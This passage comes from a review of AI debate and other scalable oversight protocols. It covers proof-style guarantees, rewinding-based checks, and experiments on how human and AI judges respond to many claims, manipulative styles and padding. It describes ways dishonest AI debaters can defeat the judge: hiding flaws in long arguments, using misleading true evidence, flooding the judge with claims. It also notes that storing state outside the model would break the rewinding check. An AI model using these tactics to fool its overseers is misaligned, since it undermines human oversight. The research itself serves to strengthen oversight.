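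Barnes and Christiano conclude that we may be able to trust an argument only if random checks would find any flaw in it, either because the argument is short or because it stays correct unless many steps are wrong. They believe many important decisions lack such an argument. An expert may have good reason to be 90% confident of an answer but be unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

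In complexity theory terms, this greatly narrows the range of problems debate can settle. With debaters of unlimited computing power, debate covers PSPACE, and cross-examination extends it to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano think we can trust only conclusions in MA, roughly the problems with short proofs that a fast checker can verify, possibly using random numbers.

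### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by giving up recursion. In their simplest protocol:

1. The first debater writes out every step from the question to the answer.
2. The second debater reads all of them and names one that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and no other.

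The honest opponent now goes through all 1,000 steps rather than 20, so it no longer has to guess where the mistake is. It can recognise the bad step because a person could assess each one. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest side needs computing time of about T log T, little more than solving the problem takes, even when the other side has unlimited computing power. The judge needs a constant number of human judgements, however large T is.

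The honest side must therefore be able to produce the complete argument in a form that careful people could check, given enough time. It must also predict accurately how people would rule on every step. The AI systems have to work through the whole argument, even though the judge reads very little of it.

People often disagree about a step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a version for uncertain judgements. In their example, a debater reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn has to exclude studies with clear flaws in their methods. The debater rejects one study and predicts that three quarters of people would agree that it is flawed. If the opponent challenges this, human raters judge the study, and the debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

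In this version, the judge's work depends on how sensitive the answer is to small changes in human judgement. Suppose that shifting the probability of each judgement by at most δ can shift the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ. The judge then needs a number of judgements that grows with K². If K stays small as the number of steps in the argument, T, grows, the judge needs far fewer judgements than there are steps. But in a chain where every step is necessary, small doubts accumulate and K can be as large as T, so the judge can need more judgements than there are steps.

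A harder limitation is that an AI system may reach an answer through shortcuts that no person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post on the protocol, considers the hope that any computation can be translated into steps that people can judge, with only a polynomial increase in their number. The translation could still be too long to produce. Squaring the number of steps, for example, would turn a million into a trillion. The post imagines a model that has learned an efficient shortcut from its training data. A version of its reasoning that people could check would be about as long as the whole dataset.

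Writing out the short version and expanding only the step that the opponent disputes does not solve the problem, because this is recursive debate again. The first debater can fill the short version with steps that neither side can verify, one of them wrong, and the opponent then has to expand all of them to find the error.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting the opponent set test problems. In the RSA case, the opponent could multiply two large primes it has chosen and ask the first debater where the factors of the product lie. A debater who can't answer has shown that it can't tell which ranges contain factors, so its claims about RSA-2048 deserve little trust. The approach works for only some problems, because it needs test problems that resemble the disputed steps and whose answers only the opponent knows.

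### Putting a probability on each step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps recursion but no longer requires the opponent to find the mistake. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The next round is about that subclaim. In the last round, a human judges whether Bob's probability was wrong, and in which direction.

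In each earlier round, the rules compare Bob's new probabilities with the one he gave before. If he said a claim was 50% likely and then gives its parts probabilities that imply 90%, Alice gains by pointing out that his first figure was too low. Bob therefore has to keep his probabilities consistent, but he can do so while staying unsure.

For example, suppose Alice defends a conclusion that depends on 1,000 steps. Bob thinks the conclusion is about 50% likely to be true and has no idea where a mistake might be. If the steps are independent, he can give each one a probability of 0.9993, because 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.50. His doubt about each step is tiny, but together these doubts account for all of his doubt about the conclusion.

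In practice, Alice would present only a few subclaims at a time. If she repeatedly splits a chain of 1,024 steps in half, Bob can give the whole chain a 50% chance of being correct, each half 71%, each quarter 84% and each eighth 92%, reaching 99.93% for a single step after ten rounds. His figures are consistent at every stage, so Alice gains nothing on average from the consistency checks. If she says the last figure is too low and the human judge finds the step correct, she gains only about 0.0007. To do well, she would have to show where Bob is badly wrong, which she can't do if she has hidden the mistake even from herself.

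In ordinary recursive debate, Alice benefits when nobody can find the flaw, because Bob has to choose a step to attack and almost always chooses a sound one. Here the advantage goes to Bob, since his doubt can stand until Alice refutes it.

### The theorem and the stability condition

Bob's tactic works just as well against an honest Alice. If all 1,024 steps are true, Bob's 50% for the conclusion was badly wrong, but Alice still gains only about 0.0007 on any one step. Bob has spread his large error across the steps, and he loses very little for the tiny error on each.

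*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore includes a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε. This is the same ρ that Li and colleagues use to measure sensitivity. It equals q when there are q subclaims and all are necessary, and 2 when there are ten reasons and any six are enough. If ρ is small and Bob is far wrong about the conclusion, he must also be noticeably wrong about some subclaim, which an honest Alice can then pick.

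The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of rounds in which Alice's claims are split, and let γ be a small probability of failure.

- **An honest prover can win.** Suppose Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and has a ρ-stable argument, each on at least a share 1 − γ of questions. Then on at least a share 1 − 2γ of questions, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
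- **A dishonest prover can't do as well.** For any strategy of Alice's, there is a strategy for Bob that holds her average payoff to at most c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here c is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is an error that Bob can shrink by using more computation.

With ρ = 2 and three rounds, an honest Alice has an expected payoff of at least 1/16, or about 0.063. An Alice who is right only half the time averages at most 0.031 plus η. Training can reward honesty as long as η is smaller than the difference between 0.063 and 0.031, which is about 0.031 before rounding.

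Only the first part needs stability. If an argument is false, Alice has to find an error in Bob's probabilities, and he can stop her from finding a useful one whether or not the argument is stable. Without stability, the protocol is still safe on average because it doesn't reward false arguments, but it may be useless because it also rejects true arguments that it can't distinguish from false ones. An honest Alice needs to find only one stable argument for her answer, however many unstable ones exist.

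The paper defends the condition on the same grounds as Li and colleagues, who distrust arguments that fail if any one of many fuzzy judgements is wrong. Mathematical proofs do depend on every step, so the paper suggests checking mathematical subclaims with a program such as Lean and using probabilities for other subclaims.

The guarantee has other limits. Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten, so Alice can't present a long list all at once. The proof constructs a suitable Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it doesn't give developers a way to train him. The result covers average payoffs over many questions, so the verdict in a particular debate can still be wrong. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional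 probabilities. The July 2026 version corrects this by using each subclaim's overall probability.

### Checking one AI system by rewinding it

All these protocols need at least one debater to argue for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask what a judge can do with a single AI system that may be lying. They cite a proof that no method can handle every case efficiently. If the answer depends on every one of many human judgements, the judge has to check them all.

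Chen and colleagues therefore assume the answer is robust, meaning it stays the same even if up to a small share, ε, of the judgements are wrong. They argue that an answer that one human error could overturn isn't very meaningful. When an answer isn't robust, they suggest adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Redundancy of this kind doesn't protect a long chain from dishonesty. Suppose an argument has 1,000 necessary steps and 100 people vote on each. A dishonest system can overturn the conclusion by misreporting 51 votes on one step, which is about 0.05% of all the votes. Asking more people makes honest mistakes less likely to change the result but leaves that percentage almost unchanged.

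Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make this approach cheaper by using something that a judge can do to an AI system but not to a person. The judge saves the system's state and later restores it, so the system has no memory of what happened in between. The protocol runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI system works out a complete record of the computation, including what it says each human judgement would be. It fixes the record but doesn't send it.
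2. The judge asks for small parts of a specially encoded version, to check that the record follows the agreed procedure and leads to the claimed answer.
3. Before each such request, the judge restores the system to the moment when it fixed the record. The system can't adjust its reply to fit earlier questions, because it doesn't remember them.
4. The judge picks some of the recorded human judgements at random and compares them with real ones.

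If the answer is false but the record follows the procedure, more than a fraction ε of the recorded judgements must be wrong. If ε is 10%, a sample of 18 judgements misses every wrong one at most about 15% of the time. When the other checks are included, one run accepts a false answer with probability at most one in three, and repeated runs reduce this further. Cross-examination uses copies for a similar purpose, to stop a debater from choosing its answer after seeing where the debate is going, but rewinding also removes the need for an opponent.

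Guan and colleagues assume that the system can't store information outside itself that survives the rewind. If it can, the guarantee fails. They also assume that saving and restoring a model takes no resources, which wouldn't be true of a large one. And they need the whole procedure for combining human judgements to be written as a circuit. That suits a fixed calculation better than an argument in ordinary language, where the debaters may disagree about how the claims combine.

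They tested the protocol with the digit classifier from the 2018 debate experiment. The classifier classified many random views of a picture, each showing six pixels, and the answer was the digit that most views supported. As the number of views rose from 256 to about 67 million, the median number of these classifications the judge needed stayed between 74 and 80. But they had selected pictures with a clear majority, and they point out that for a simple majority the judge could have sampled about as many views without help from an AI system. The experiment shows that the judge's work stays small for robust questions, but it does not measure how many real questions are robust.

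### When a debate shows only part of the evidence

A debate can also mislead the judge when every statement is true, because the judge hears only the evidence the debaters choose to reveal. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model this with a world of many separate facts, all known to the debaters. Each debater gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing one true fact at a time, up to N facts each. The judge knows each fact's prior probability and updates correctly on the facts revealed, but ignores why the debaters chose them. Each debater wants the judge's final estimate to be closer to its own answer than to the opponent's.

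If the answer depends on at most N facts, the honest debater can reveal them all and truth is the best strategy, but with just one more fact the debate can fail completely in the worst case. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause problems for debate.

The first requires a whole set of facts to be true, much as a dependent chain does. Suppose the conclusion depends on ten facts, all of them true, but each had only a 50% chance beforehand. Each debater has five turns. The honest debater reveals five of the facts, and the opponent spends its turns on irrelevant ones. Five facts remain unknown to the judge, who puts the probability of the conclusion at 1 in 32, or about 3%. The honest debater loses despite arguing for a true conclusion, because five turns were too few to reveal all ten facts.

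With another kind of question, the outcome stays uncertain until the last fact. Suppose the answer is "yes" if an odd number of the relevant facts are true. Each new fact can reverse the answer, so a judge who has seen all but one may still put the chance of "yes" at 50%. A judge who expects most of the facts to be false is instead very confident after each turn and changes sides after the next.

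Distracting evidence causes a third kind of failure. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is safe. The dishonest debater reveals that an inspector once found a crack in it, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal that engineers repaired it. Both facts are true, but together they don't help the judge decide whether the bridge is safe. In a worse case, the honest debater needs several facts to explain away one. A Gish gallop exploits the same imbalance, but here every claim is true, so a judge who only looks for false claims will miss the problem.

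Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the order of speakers as a warning test. If speaking last makes a large difference, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The test would detect the failure in the question about odd numbers if the judge expects most of the facts to be false, because the judge then sides with whoever spoke last. If each fact is as likely to be true as false, the test would miss the failure, because the judge stays at 50% in either order. It would also miss the failure in the case of the ten facts, where the judge ends at 3% whichever side speaks first.

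If the facts differ enough in importance, debaters can settle most of a question by revealing only the ones that matter most. Kovařík and Carey prove a bound for the case where each turn reveals one binary digit of a fact and each fact can influence the answer half as much as the one before. The error is then at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where N is the number of turns each debater gets and L measures how much the answer can vary. With sixteen turns each, the error is at most L/16.

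### The case for separate reasons

Debate works much better in this model when the facts are independent pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question. Kovařík and Carey give the example of weighing the pros and cons of a car. Each fact shifts the judge's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, by a fixed amount:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + the sum of the shifts

Each debater's best strategy is to present its strongest evidence. The order of speakers makes no difference, and neither side gains by timing a surprise. The single best answer for both debaters is the estimate the judge will reach after hearing the best N pieces of evidence from each side.

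The judge can also limit how much a debater gains by giving many reasons. If debaters present their strongest evidence first, each new reason can be no stronger than the one before it. Suppose the losing side's latest reason favours its answer by 1.3 to 1 and it has three turns left. Those turns can shift the odds by at most a factor of 1.3³, or about 2.2. If that wouldn't change the winner, the judge can end the debate.

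A cap on the number of arguments can still mislead the judge. Suppose one side has ten independent reasons and the other has four, each favouring its side by 1.3 to 1, and the judge starts at even odds. Given all the evidence, the judge should think the first side's answer is 83% likely. With five turns each, the judge hears five reasons against four and puts it at only 57%. This error disappears only if the evidence left unheard is equally strong on both sides. Limits that keep out a Gish gallop can therefore also weaken an honest case made up of many small reasons. A debater with such a case might do better to summarise it in one claim and let the opponent attack the summary, as Irving and colleagues proposed.

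These results depend on the judge knowing how strong each reason is and that the reasons are independent. Kovařík and Carey build that knowledge into the model, but a real judge may treat ten reasons from one source as if they were independent.

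## Do many weak claims sway human judges?

A Gish gallop works only if judges give credit for claims that don't deserve it. Most of the evidence on whether people do this concerns how long a case is or how many claims it contains. Neither measure separates a list of loose claims from a dependent chain, which can also be long and contain many claims.

### The detective-story experiment

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported an experiment on manipulative styles of argument in AI debates. They used four short mysteries with known solutions, such as the theft of a diamond necklace at a cocktail party. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each debater described the case, argued for its accusation, and gave a rebuttal. The debaters could interpret the evidence freely but couldn't invent any. The judges read the debate but not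 the mystery itself.

Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones, for 68 debates in total. In each manipulated debate, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles. They rewrote the side accusing the culprit as often as the side accusing the innocent suspect, so a shift towards the manipulated side can't be explained just by judges finding the truth.

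The analysis covers 369 people. Each judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for choosing the side that accused the culprit. On average, the manipulations shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

| Style | What the debater does | Shift towards that debater | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Keeps returning to one fact from the opening and weighs everything else against it | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
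| Fallacies | Uses the same facts but reasons badly from them, for example with a false dilemma | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Adds a second reason, with its own facts | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

The interval for each style includes zero, since only 72 to 76 people saw each one. The experiment is fairly good evidence that these styles work as a group, but it doesn't establish that any particular one does.

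The comparison with ordinary debates is also odd, because using a manipulative style gave the first speaker no advantage. The first speaker won 71% of the votes in ordinary debates, 67% when using a manipulative style, and 50% when the opponent used one. The 8.6-point shift is half the gap between the last two figures. Only 72 people judged ordinary debates, so the lack of advantage may be due to chance.

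Liu and colleagues also tested each manipulated debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away. They rewrote the debates that failed this test until they passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure how much these styles can sway judges in examples selected as promising, and a typical long-winded speech might sway them less. The result is still relevant to AI debate, because training also favours whatever has persuaded a judge.

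### An extra reason that nobody answered

Of the four results, the verbosity result is the closest to the question about weak claims, but it doesn't test them. In the example Liu and colleagues gave the debater, the short version says that muddy footprints connect Daniel to the garden. The verbose version adds that somebody broke the latch on the rear gate and that Daniel was seen nearby. The verbose version is a convergent argument with two relevant reasons, and a judge who becomes more suspicious of Daniel after hearing the second isn't obviously making a mistake.

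An extra reason can still mislead a judge. In the necklace story, the best clue was a set of marks in the bedroom carpet that pointed to a guest in high heels. The side accusing the innocent Colonel Barrow added that he wore a baggy suit with large pockets. One judge sided against the colonel because the pockets seemed to be better evidence of opportunity than the marks were. But the pockets show only that he could have carried a necklace, while the marks are evidence of who went into the room.

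Liu and colleagues kept the other side's speeches unchanged to make the debates comparable, so the opponent never replied to the extra reason. A successful Gish gallop also leaves claims unanswered, so the experiment reproduces that part of it well. But an opponent who could respond might have pointed out that large pockets prove very little, and AI debate relies on opponents to make such rebuttals.

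The fallacy debates come closer to testing structure. The debater used the same facts in the same order, and only the reasoning from those facts to the conclusion got worse. If judges were good at noticing weak links, the debater should have lost votes. The estimate was a gain of 7.1 points, with an interval that extends down to a loss of 3.9. This is discouraging evidence about whether ordinary readers spot bad inferences unprompted, though here too the opponent didn't point them out. Liu and colleagues didn't vary whether the arguments formed a chain or a list, so the experiment can't show whether these readers could tell the two apart.

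People who correctly identified the manipulative debater voted for that debater 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they found the culprit about as often as everyone else did (52% against 51%). This is probably because distrusting a manipulative debater helps when the debater is wrong and hurts when the debater is right, and half of the manipulative debaters in this experiment were right.

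### Speaking order and physical evidence

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any of the four styles. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the ordinary debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

Liu and colleagues treat this as a clean measure of the effect of speaking order because the culprit's accuser spoke first in half of the stories. But there were only four stories, and the order within each one never changed. Among the 242 people whose written explanations they analysed, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the culprit's accuser went first, and 51% and 29% in the other two. Those other two debates may simply have been harder to judge. Swapping the speakers within each story would have separated the effect of order from the difficulty of the debate.

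Similarly, nearly all of the accuracy advantage of people who cited physical evidence comes from the necklace story. There, 29 of the 34 people who cited it were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who didn't. In a story about a missing quarterback, those who cited it were right less often than the others (63% against 76%), and in the remaining two stories only three people cited it at all. So the result mainly shows that people who noticed the decisive clue in one story usually got that story right. Relying on physical evidence also didn't protect judges from the manipulations, since those who relied on it chose the manipulated side 69% of the time.

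### Number and quality of arguments

Psychologists were studying how the number of arguments affects persuasion decades before AI debate existed. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo ran the best-known experiment in 1984. Participants read a case for making students pass an exam before graduating. Some learned that the exam might start the following year, which gave them a stake in it, while others learned that it might start in ten years. The case contained either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak.

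People with little at stake responded to the number of arguments and not to their quality, according to a Japanese summary of the experiment, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number"). For people with a stake, additional strong arguments made the case more persuasive, while additional weak ones made it less persuasive.

Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, connect the first result to the rule of thumb that longer messages are stronger, which people can follow without assessing any of the arguments.

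*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) explains that, in Petty and Cacioppo's theory, people need both the motivation and the ability to assess a message before they respond to its quality. A conscientious debate judge should be motivated, much like a reader with a stake in the answer, and a Gish gallop would backfire with such a judge who can also assess the arguments. A motivated judge who lacks that ability may end up counting them instead.

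Studies of whether more arguments persuade people better have had mixed results. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found nearly the reverse of the 1984 result: six arguments persuaded more than two among people who expected to discuss the topic later, but the number made no difference to people who didn't. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes a test similar to the 1984 one, also with three or nine arguments, in which the students with a stake were voting on their own final exam questions. It found no significant main effect on any measure. The arguments were of moderate quality, which could explain why more of them didn't help with involved readers, but nine should still have persuaded uninvolved readers more than three.

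The finding that involved people respond to argument quality is better supported. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* reports that many studies have confirmed it, though often with Petty and Cacioppo's own materials.

The evidence that weak arguments dilute strong ones is less settled. The few early tests conflicted. A later experiment, also about graduation exams, separately varied the number of strong arguments, the number of weak ones and the reader's involvement, and it clearly supported dilution. A judge who reacts this way will resist padding, but will also penalise an honest debater for adding modest reasons to strong ones, as will a judge who averages the scores of individual arguments.

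### Why long chains seem too likely

People also make a mistake that favours chains. In Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), participants chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices showed that they judged the probability of the whole series to be too close to that of each event in it. They overestimated the chance that every event would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

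A judge who makes Bar-Hillel's error will overrate a chain of five steps that are each 90% likely, which has only a 59% chance of holding, and the error grows as the chain gets longer. The same judge will underrate a list in which any one claim would be enough. If ten independent claims are each 10% likely, there is a 65% chance that at least one is true.

This overestimation has held up better than the effect of argument number. *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) noted that earlier experiments had demonstrated it but not explained it. The study tested events with and without causal links and concluded that people use different strategies in different situations. This is useful here because the steps of an argument are linked too. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) gave people more experience with the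 individual events. Their estimates then followed the true probabilities more closely, but they still overestimated just as much. This suggests that a judge could be well informed about every step and still trust the chain too much.

None of these experiments involved a debate, so the predictions in the table are extrapolations.

| Tendency | Prediction for a list of weak claims | Prediction for a dependent chain |
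|---|---|---|
| Counting arguments instead of assessing them | Every added claim helps | Every added step helps, even though it is another place where the argument can fail |
| Letting weak arguments dilute strong ones | Added claims hurt | A weak step hurts, but less than it should if the conclusion depends on it |
| Overestimating the chance that everything in a series is true | No advantage, and the judge may undervalue the list if any one claim would be enough | The argument seems more likely to be right than it is, especially if it is long |

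If judges do overestimate chains, the opponent can simply tell them to multiply the probabilities of the steps, though judges may not listen.

### Claim density in AI persuasion

The psychologists compared messages with at most nine arguments. An AI system can make several times as many claims in a short conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 people in Britain on political issues, and counted the checkable factual claims the models made.

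They gave the models eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Providing facts and evidence was the most persuasive. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further opinion shift of about 0.3 points.

Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When instructed to provide information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. That is roughly 16 true claims and 10 false ones, compared with at most 8 true and about 2 false.

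The false claims don't seem to have been especially persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They also didn't find that inaccurate claims persuaded more once they controlled for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of making so many claims. This is still a problem for AI debate, because a dishonest debater only needs false claims to work as well as true ones.

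Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with people, including 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The models were more persuasive. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

The debaters returned for a second round after about eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI system. The AI system still beat them by 4.1 points. The researchers then limited it to human-length messages sent at human speed. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

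Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than word count did, so people were not just responding to length.

Listeners were very poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. This is probably the most worrying result for anyone relying on an unaided human judge, and it would suit a debater who rushes through many weak claims.

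Still, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5. They were then as persuasive as the limited AI system, which made about 12. The limit changed the length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't tell why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little to the effect. The listener may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, as the careless readers in the 1984 experiment seemed to. Or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that the listener finds convincing. The listener may then be responding to that one good reason and ignoring the rest, which would be sensible.

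These conversations also had only one persuader, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. Nobody but the listener was there to challenge the claims, and the listener didn't have to reach a correct answer. Counting claims also doesn't distinguish 37 loose assertions from 37 facts that support one another.

### When debate helps people

Human judges look better in other experiments. On Michael and colleagues' reading task, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, even though the debates were about a third shorter.

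*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used the same kind of reading task with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested disputed claims about COVID-19, on which judges already had opinions. Debate improved their accuracy by about ten points over consultancy. The results of a more recent paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also favour human judges.

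By comparison, the human judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment were right about 51% of the time even in the ordinary debates, which is no better than chance. They read six scripted speeches and couldn't ask anything, whereas Michael and colleagues' judges could question the debaters and ask for more rounds. Manipulative style probably influences judges more when they have little other information.

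The reading-task experiments also gave judges verified quotations. In Khan and colleagues' debates, software checked each quotation against the story and marked the ones that matched. Debaters could still assert anything, but judges could see which claims came with text from the story. This makes a Gish gallop harder, because most claims in a rapid list will have no quotation to support them. Michael and colleagues' cap on quotation also left room for only one or two useful passages per turn.

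Verified quotations don't help against claims that are true but prove little. A debater could have quoted the story's mention of the colonel's baggy suit, and the judge would still have had to work out that large pockets are weak evidence of theft.

In Michael and colleagues' study, both debaters had the same character limit per turn, so neither could win by saying more, as a verbose debater could in the detective stories. The strongest evidence that such limits matter comes from outside debate, from the AI system that lost its advantage when it had to write as briefly and slowly as a person.

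It is unclear how much either rule contributed to the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues also applied both rules to consultancy, so debate's ten-point advantage measures only the value of having an opponent. These studies also didn't compare dependent chains with loose claims of the same length and accuracy, so the judges may have done well by checking quotations and listening to rebuttals, without paying much attention to the arguments' structure.

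## Do many weak claims sway AI judges?

An AI judge may give credit to claims that don't deserve any, even though a long transcript doesn't tire it as it might a person. Researchers have tested this by varying the number of arguments in a short text and by lengthening an answer without adding content. Neither kind of test compares chains of dependent reasoning with lists of loose claims.

### More arguments in the same number of words

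In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had AI judges decide 15 appeal cases in which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote submissions of up to 300 words for each side. In each trial, an AI judge read the facts, the legal question and one submission per side, written by different advocates, then named a winner. The 20 judges included several models tested with both more and less reasoning.

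Competent judges had split on these cases, so there was no answer key. The experiment therefore shows what sways an AI judge, but not whether the judge is swayed towards the correct answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the separate arguments in every submission. For 15 of the 20 judges, the side with more arguments won more than half the time. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the factor by which one more argument multiplies a side's odds of winning, derived from Suttle and Lillis's regression.

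| Judge | Trials won by the side with more arguments | Effect of one more argument on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 59% | × 1.39 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 57% | × 1.39 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning | 54% | × 1.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 52% (not significant) | × 1.16 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 46% | × 0.97 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, shorter reasoning | 43% | × 0.79 |

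The number of arguments had a significant effect on 12 judges in the regression, and ten of them favoured more arguments. It had a significant effect on only eight in the simpler comparison of win rates, and three of those favoured fewer. The effects are modest. One more argument would raise a 50% chance of winning to 58% with the Qwen judges in the table and to 54% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but lower it to 44% with Gemini 3 Pro.

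Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were among the newest judges in the experiment, so their results might mean that better models resist padding. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the advocates, and it made the fewest arguments per submission, averaging 3.5 against 4.3 for Claude. If the Gemini judge favored its own model's writing, it would appear to prefer fewer arguments. The regression used argument count as its only predictor, so it can't separate these explanations or show whether sides with more arguments won because they had better cases.

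The argument counts are unreliable. Two research assistants counted the arguments in 50 submissions and gave the same count for only one, mainly because one of them consistently split the text more finely. Claude's counts correlated only moderately (0.55) with the reconciled human counts. Random counting errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so the true effect of the number of arguments could be larger than measured.

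Suttle and Lillis defined an argument as a freestanding point that directly supports the advocate's position. A chain of five dependent steps could therefore count as one argument, while five separate points would count as five, whether they were loose assertions or good independent reasons. A judge who favours five good reasons over one may be right. Submissions were also limited to 300 words, so four arguments got about 75 words each. The experiment tests the effect of dividing a short submission into more arguments. It doesn't show how a judge would respond to the 37 or so claims that Hackenburg and colleagues' AI system made in a conversation.

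### Content, form and speaking order

Which model argued mattered much more than how many arguments it made. The stronger advocate in a pair won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge, and 63% to just over 90% of the time in each judge's most lopsided pairing. GPT-5.1 was the strongest advocate and GPT-4o the weakest, yet both made about 3.7 arguments per submission.

Suttle and Lillis tried to find out whether the strong advocates had better legal points or just presented them better. They had GPT-4o argue against itself, giving one copy a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, and did the same with GPT-5.1. Across four judges, the copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates from 51% to 68%, but only the largest difference was significant by itself. The summary seemed to help GPT-4o more, as we would expect if the weaker advocate had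 been missing good points.

This is fair evidence that legal content has some influence on AI judges. It doesn't show how large that influence is compared with style's, and Suttle and Lillis say they can't measure this comparison.

They also asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of submissions, each pair arguing the same side of the same case. Both graduates preferred GPT-5.1's submissions overall, as the AI judges did. But the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o least persuasive, and neither graduate ranked it last. The AI judges may have been responding to something that lawyers don't value. The graduates are a weak standard of comparison, though, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, and coin flips would agree on about 90.

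A judge can also seem hard to sway because it can't tell the two sides apart. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 11% of its verdicts, and GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed 58%. GPT-5-nano had seemed one of the least persuadable judges. But when they gave it only an argument against the answer it had reached unaided, it changed its answer 82% of the time, compared with 7% to 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is therefore reassuring that the number of arguments doesn't sway an AI judge only if the judge can also recognise a strong one.

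### Padding and fuller answers

In the detective-story experiment, the verbose debater gave an extra reason and also used more words. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested the effect of length separately by giving five AI judges pairs of answers to the same question. In 50 pairs, a model had elaborated on one answer without adding new facts, making it about 2.8 times as long as the other. The judge could choose either answer or call a tie, and Soumik treated a tie as correct.

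The verbosity bias score was the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. It was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers, at −0.12.

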